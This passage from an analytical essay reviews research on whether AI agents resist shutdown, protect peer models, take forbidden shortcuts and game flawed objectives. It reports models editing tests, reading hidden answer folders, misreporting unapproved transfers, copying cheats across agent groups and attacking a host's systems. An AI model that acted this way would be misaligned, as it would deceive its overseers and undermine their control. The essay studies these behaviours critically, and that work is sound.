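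There also seem to have been only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

A second experiment did include a task, which was to fetch treasure. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route led through poison, four models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the researchers told the models only that an agent stepping into the poison would "die soon", not whether it would reach the treasure first. An agent that cared only about the treasure should have gone ahead if it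 expected to get there in time, but would have lost nothing by staying out if it expected to die on the way. We can't tell which models were reasoning instrumentally without knowing whether they expected to reach the treasure.

The first experiment can't test instrumental convergence, because its agents have no final goal that survival could serve. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to the models' training text, since people who write about decisions and resources often write about how to stay alive.

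### Protecting someone else

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models also break rules to keep other models running. In their experiments, a model assessed another AI's work or managed the server that stored the other AI's files, and doing the job honestly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All eight models misbehaved at least some of the time, for example by inflating the assessment, interfering with the shutdown or moving the files to safety. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone. The model learned about its relationship with the other AI from documents it read while working.

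Saving another AI doesn't help a model finish an assessment, so it is hard to see this as an instrumental subgoal. The models did give more protection to AIs with a record of cooperation. That could be instrumental, since a cooperative AI might be useful later, but a loyal person would behave the same way.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, compared the endangered AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Models protected the human about as much as the AI. This makes special loyalty among AIs unlikely and suggests that models have learned a broader reluctance to harm colleagues. In another Fortune (2026) article, Potter and colleagues had proposed similar explanations, including patterns learned from human data and "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

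The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect in most scenarios but not its size. Some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers couldn't reproduce their own figures when they reran that model without changing anything on their side.

In the Qwen 3.5 family, which ranges from 2 to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to show the behavior more. Extra reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. If careful planning caused the behavior, one would instead expect it to become more common as models get better at planning.

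### The same decision from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's recommendations were consistent across roles, instead of asking it whether it wants to survive. They showed the model the test scores of an AI system in current use and of a slightly better candidate to replace it. The model then recommended keeping the old system or switching. It did this twice with the same scores, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the candidate.

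A model that judged only by the scores would make the same recommendation whether it was the old system or the candidate to replace it. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 percent of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. Models often brought up the costs of switching in the old system's role but dismissed them in the candidate's role.

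The comparison rules out ordinary caution about upgrades, because a cautious model would be cautious in both roles. But it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns would score high even if it had no interest in its own survival. One test would be to ask the same models to represent each of two rival brands of coffee machine. If they were just as partisan, the bias would have little to do with self-preservation.

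More reasoning weakened the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 70 percent of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and 38 percent when it reasoned at length. This would be expected if models side with their role by habit and sometimes correct themselves on reflection, but it is harder to explain if they had worked out that survival serves their goals.

### Suspicion and imitation

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than it otherwise would. In the math test, suspicion seems to have made Gemini more likely to resist shutdown, because it took the shutdown message for a puzzle. In the blackmail test, according to Chin, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. So testers can't correct for suspicion by assuming that true rates are always higher, or always lower, than the measured rates.

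Imitation is harder to remove, since language models learn from text in which people try to stay alive and fictional computers refuse to be switched off. If a chatbot is mostly playing a character, as the persona selection model proposes, a threatening scenario may simply bring out a character who fights back. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI has this effect. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of such writing. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Later stages of training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

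Chin reports a similar result from Anthropic. Training Claude on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail under threat of shutdown from 65 to 19 percent in the company's own test.

A model's behavior can involve both imitation and instrumental reasoning. You may have learned from other people that cars need fuel, but you still stop for fuel because the tank is low. A model could likewise learn about avoiding shutdown from science fiction, or from Omohundro, and then do it when it helps. Testers can check for this by changing only whether avoiding shutdown helps, and seeing whether the model still does it when it doesn't.

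### When the shortcut stops helping

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most careful experiment of this kind so far. It uses seven office-like tasks, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut. In one, the agent must handle a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team. In another, it must finish an analysis before its computer goes out of service and could interfere with the schedule. The other five involve an audit, a request for computing time, a software update, a training run that is about to end, and a queue of support tickets.

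The prompts described the job but didn't point to the shortcut. Agents learned about the shortcut and the rules from the files and tools in their workspace. Ten models each did every task in eight variants, three times per variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the agents had done, so the main result didn't depend on interpreting their reasoning.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The software found 84, and the researchers added two after checking by hand. Two Gemini models accounted for 57, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs.

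Each variant had 210 runs. The counts below follow from the published totals and differences.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, approved route works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
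| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved route increased shortcut use the most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. But the cleanest comparison is between the two variants in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Making the shortcut useless in one of them cut its use by 7.6 points, almost to zero. Agents acting out of habit, or playing a rule-breaking character, would have had less reason to stop. The agents seem to have taken the shortcut because it helped with the task, which is an instrumental reason.

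Taking a permitted shortcut isn't disobedience, however, so that comparison doesn't show that agents will break rules for instrumental reasons. The blocked variant is better evidence that they will, since agents took the shortcut in 37 of its 210 runs. In the other 173 they didn't, and most of those runs ended with the task unfinished. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both tried the approved steps and were left 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

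Higher stakes made no difference. An agent that reasons instrumentally should try harder when more depends on success, but these variants were a weak test of that because the approved route still worked. With that route available, agents finished the task almost 99 percent of the time, so they had little to gain from a shortcut however important the task was. A better test would raise the stakes while blocking the approved route.

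Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases with help from AI models and judged that 83 were real shortcuts. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting, so ignorance explains few of them. Agents clearly mentioned a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts and behaved well in ten of those, though they could have suspected a test in others without saying so.

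Some agents also misreported what they had done. One said finance had approved a transfer that nobody had approved. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of a coherent plan against the user. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most shortcuts, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Reminding agents to report problems reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an accepted way to record that they were stuck had the same effect.

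Mia Hopman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a March 2026 study, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarize it, agents in realistic scenarios seldom schemed to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals, but the rates were very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged them to act independently. The two studies' rates can't be compared, because Hopman and colleagues counted hidden pursuit of goals that nobody had assigned, whereas *Instrumental Choices* counted shortcuts even if they were taken openly.

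*Instrumental Choices* is good evidence that current agents sometimes act for instrumental reasons. It is weaker evidence that they converge on the same subgoals, because each of its seven tasks had a different shortcut and only some of the shortcuts involved survival or resources.

### One model at sixteen points in training

If training a model to succeed teaches it to value whatever helps it succeed, subgoals like survival should show up more as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at different stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check, mostly in fields like math and programming.

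They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, on subjects such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply showed the relevant kind of instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Replies judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
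| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall, but the rise is less certain. Most of it came before reinforcement learning began, and the increase from 38.2 to 46.1 percent is a difference of six scenarios out of 76. The peak at step 200 could easily be chance, since the copies saved just before and after it scored 34.2 and 38.2 percent. The fall continued over several copies and ended at nine scenarios, compared with 19 in the first copy. A larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, though they tested only its first and last copies.

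The scoring is not very reliable. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same replies, it agreed with GPT-4o 69 percent of the time on average, and 88 percent for the final model. At the peak, agreement was only 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The paper also reports different p-values for the same two tests of the fall from first copy to last, with 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract and 0.009 and 0.02 in the body. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion doesn't change, but a reader can't tell which figures are right.

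The limit on reply length may explain the fall instead. Alparslan and colleagues capped every reply at 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, and models often write longer reasoning after this kind of training. If the later copies did so, some replies may have hit the limit before reaching a plan, leaving less for the judge to flag.

The scenarios also measure what a model writes in answer to leading questions. One question is how the model would handle climate skeptics at a conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A lower score might mean that the model has become less inclined to scheme, or only less inclined to describe scheming. *Peer preservation in LLMs* gives some reason to consider the second possibility. In a sister version of the same model, the total rate of misbehavior on behalf of peers hardly changed over training, but the model moved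 files to safety less often and more often behaved well only when monitored.

Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea that any training for success strengthens these subgoals. But money or a longer life would do little to help a model solve a math problem. Training on projects that last for weeks would be a much better test, because survival and resources would often help a model complete them.

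### How to design a stronger test

A test of convergence should put agents with many different final goals in the same environment. Suppose testers build a simulated office and give each agent one of 30 goals, such as sorting an archive or designing a garden. Every agent learns that it will shut down at noon. For ten of the goals, the agent could achieve more by running past noon. Another ten are sure to be finished by then. For the last ten, shutdown would help, as it would if the agent were trying to cut the office's electricity use and its own computer used the most.

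The last group is important because of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad explains. Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent the press if it expects to do better by staying on, and try to cause it if it expects to do better by being shut down. The last ten agents should therefore seek their own shutdown if they are reasoning instrumentally, but resist like the rest if they are acting on a survival instinct or a habit picked up from fiction.

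If agents resisted shutdown in 15 percent of runs when staying on helped them reach their goal and in 5 percent when it didn't, its usefulness would account for the 10-point difference, and something else would have to explain the other 5 percent. Testers would need about 140 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would learn more by adding new goals than by repeating the same few, because the claim is about agents with many different goals.

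*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work, using six scenarios that resemble interruptions in real use. Testers could insert the same request early in a task, near the end and after it, to see whether agents resist more when they have more work left.

Tests need to vary an agent's ability to pursue a subgoal separately from how useful the subgoal is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that in their blocked variant, an agent needed both a reason to use the shortcut and the skill to do so, so an agent that didn't use it may have been obedient or unable. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether agents scheme of their own accord and, in separate runs, whether they can scheme successfully with guidance. However, it tested older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o to simulate the results of the agents' actions. Testing current models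 this way in a working environment would be more informative.

Testers should also publish their predictions in advance. They can get exact ones from Krakovna and Kramar's bound on how often a trained agent should avoid shutdown. Testers could train a few hundred small agents from different random starting points, then place them in new situations with 1, 3 or 9 suitable states to revisit. At least 50, 75 and 90 percent of the agents, respectively, should avoid shutdown. If far fewer did, the most likely explanation would be that the goals consistent with the training are not all equally probable, as the bound assumes.

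Finally, some of the agents should have learned nothing from human text, so that they couldn't have got the idea of resisting shutdown from a novel. Nearly all the recent experiments use language models, but some agents, such as the CoinRun agent and KataGo, learn only by trial and error in a simulated world. Thorstad discusses a newer example from Cullen and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train agents in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares.

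Trial and error teaches an agent to avoid whatever ended its rewards in the past, so an agent that experienced shutdown in training may avoid it out of habit. An agent that never experienced shutdown may not know what its off switch does. To avoid both problems, testers could let an agent learn to predict the switch's effects during a period when it earns no rewards, then give it a goal and see whether it uses what it learned. This requires an agent that can plan with its own model of the world. If such agents avoided the switch when staying on would serve their goals, and used it when shutting down would, neither habit nor imitation of human writing could easily explain the result.

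## Do strong optimizers find loopholes that nobody foresaw?

Tests of shared subgoals are hard to interpret because testers have to work out what an agent wanted. A loophole forecast avoids much of this difficulty because it starts from a written objective. If exploiting a flaw in that objective earns a higher score than doing what the designer intended, the forecast is that a strong enough optimizer will tend to exploit the flaw, by means the designer did not foresee. This is called specification gaming, and many researchers also call it "reward hacking", though some keep that term for cases during training.

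Testers can plant a flaw and count how often agents exploit it, but they already know about that flaw. Most of the evidence about unforeseen exploits therefore comes from accidents.

### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

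The researchers did not expect this, but anyone who knew that the targets came back would probably have thought of circling if they had asked how to score points without finishing.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, some of which exposed bugs in the researchers' code. Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind described similar cases in 2020. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells two of them. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of the ball instead, which fooled its human judge, and a simulated body used a bug to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk.

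These collections can't show how often optimizers exploit flaws, because they leave out the optimizers that did what their designers wanted. Lists of convergent species are selective in the same way. The collections also miss many exploits, because researchers usually fix the bug without publishing what happened.

### Winning without playing better

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to beat a strong chess engine. Some attacked the game environment instead of trying to outplay the engine. A forecaster using chess ratings would have been right about which side played better chess but could still have been wrong about the recorded result.

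*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found the same behavior in tic-tac-toe. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board to give itself two in a row. The quoted examples come from runs labeled "creative" and "evil", so the prompts may have led to this behavior.

METR reported in June 2025 that models such as o3 were cheating on its tests of AI research, for example by tampering with the timer used to score them. Asking a model not to cheat did not solve the problem. In METR's comparison of prompts, which Rogero reproduces, the model cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. All the percentages are multiples of five, so METR may have run each prompt only 20 times, and the rise to 95 percent could easily be chance.

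### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, a model might have to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

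GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, which involves changes to large software projects, but only 2.9 percent (apparently 3 of 103) of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others obeyed the rule against editing them but wrote programs that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or that made every comparison with the expected answer count as a match. Zhong and colleagues had deliberately introduced the contradiction that made the tasks impossible, but they had not told the models how to get around it.

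Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent when the researchers told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 when the models could flag the problem for a human and quit. This option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. *Instrumental Choices* similarly found that agents took fewer shortcuts when they had an accepted way to record that they were stuck.

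### Leaving the answers in the room

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested newer models on 89 programming tasks that they could complete honestly. Each task had an added folder containing the official solution and the hidden tests, and software recorded whether the agent accessed those files. The table leaves out runs that crashed or ran out of time.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
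|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 of 86 (48%) | 52 of 87 (60%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 of 89 (45%) | 22 of 88 (25%) | 4 of 88 (5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 87 (34%) | 14 of 88 (16%) | 0 of 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 88 (31%) | 15 of 86 (17%) | 0 of 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 of 88 (23%) | 10 of 85 (12%) | 0 of 88 |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about the folder would remove the folder. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as an instruction not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. Claude Opus 5 once told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which an agent trying to cheat would be unlikely to do. But the software could detect only the planted exploits, so agents may have cheated in other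 ways.

The same models cheated at very different rates on other tests. Roth and colleagues ran all of them except Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks, and on *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming test, where they cheated on at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four when the answers were in a folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, sensibly warns against combining such results into one rate.

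Some high rates of reward hacking may not reflect cheating. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents did machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as overlap between the training and test data. AI judges classified 57 percent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking, and a prompt about valid methods lowered this by only about 6 percentage points. But an agent could have submitted the same solution without noticing the overlap.

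Existing benchmarks also have flaws that nobody planted. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known programming benchmark. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

A model has to find a flaw and then choose to use it in order to exploit it. Suppose a weak model finds 10 percent of flaws and uses 80 percent of those it finds, so it exploits 8 percent. A stronger model that finds 90 percent and uses half of those exploits 45 percent. If developers then train an even stronger model that finds every flaw but uses only 2 percent of them, the rate falls to 2 percent. Greater capability should make models better at finding flaws, but it doesn't determine whether they will use them.

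In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a cheating rate of 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50 percent for models with 7 or 8 billion. Training matters as well as size. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings to compare four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. In one setting, a model could meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent, so a model that gamed 10 percent of the time beforehand would do so 13 to 27 percent of the time afterward.

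In a separate comparison, all six models gamed more when they reasoned at length than when they reasoned briefly, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. This is some evidence that models reason their way into exploiting a specification, but the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning at all. In the earlier tests of self-preservation, however, longer reasoning often weakened the bias.

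Other evidence suggests that developers can reduce cheating while making models more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The card also reports about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6.

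A skeptic might, with good reason, put less weight on Astra's zero than on the direction of these results.

OpenAI based the test on a known incident, so it may not reveal much about exploits of a different kind. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

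Comparisons across many models are mixed too. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models except among GPT models, Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern except among Claude models, and more capable models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench.

Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Roth and colleagues found that agents cheated more on harder tasks. Any fixed set of tasks is easier for a more capable model, so the model may cheat less simply because it can do the work. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks at the limit of its ability.

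Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard tasks after removing every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly all the models searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui concludes that they learned to search in training environments that did leak answers, and that the searching is not a sign of intelligence. It still fits the forecast that training will reinforce any exploit that works, but it is poor evidence that these models can discover new exploits.

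### One cheat, many agents

A group of agents can exploit a flaw that most of its members would never find, because only one has to notice it and the others can copy it.

Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The theorem's text stayed the same, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The designers had blocked several commands that could be misused, but not the one this agent needed. The system added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

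*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such copying, with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, with instructions that forbade cheating and let them report a faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

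Even in the first round, when there was no earlier work to copy, 133 of 408 agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. It probably stayed that high because the example also showed agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

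Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the other agents cheated 2 percent of the time. Some of that gap may have other causes, because Vaid did not randomly assign most of the cheating neighbors. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

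Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted. In tests by Roth and colleagues, its predecessor, Opus 5, was one of the models that cheated on at least 78 percent of ImpossibleBench tasks. The newer model may be more honest, or the difference may come from Vaid's explicit rule and the option to report.

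It is less clear how much copying matters outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that found a message board full of exploits may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### How much of the forecast has come true?

There is strong evidence that capable agents often exploit flaws in a written objective, but not that they always will, since measured rates range from zero to 100 percent. An agent that cares about what the designer wanted can find a flaw and report it. Defenders of the forecast could reply that such an agent was never optimizing the written objective, but they would then need a way to check this that doesn't rely on whether the agent cheated.

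The forecast is more reliable for a training process than for the agent it produces. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so an exploit that earns a high score will tend to become more common. Whether the finished agent looks for new exploits depends on what else it learned, which developers can influence.

It is harder to say how many exploits were unforeseeable. A model looking in a folder of solutions is as predictable as some students looking at answers left in the exam room. Stronger evidence of surprise comes from incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. According to Rogero, the models had spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. Someone could have predicted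 that models under pressure to pass a test would look for the answers, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would do it this way.

### Does this support the forecast of shared subgoals?

Forecasts that agents will exploit loopholes have been easier to test than forecasts of instrumental convergence, because the objective is written down and software can score the exploit. A program can pass an impossible test only by exploiting a loophole, so a single pass is clear evidence that it did. Testers can also close the loophole and run the same agent again. To test instrumental convergence, they need agents with many different goals, which they usually have to infer from behavior.

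Success at forecasting loopholes gives the subgoal forecast some indirect support. Thorstad argued that designers could choose an AI's goals so that it had no reason to harm people. Specification gaming shows that designers often fail to write down what they want, so an AI trained on their objective could learn a goal they never intended. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a visible score in new kinds of tasks, even when this makes it do the task worse. A model with such a lasting goal might have reason to seek control over how people score it.

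The models that attacked Hugging Face acquired access and a way to communicate, which are the kinds of resources that a subgoal forecast would include. But they all seem to have had the same goal, a better result on a test, so the attack is evidence that agents will seek resources for that goal, not that agents with very different goals will do the same.

An agent can also exploit a loophole without pursuing any of the subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation. The boat in CoastRunners kept catching fire, and the agent steering it didn't try to prevent this because it could score more by circling.
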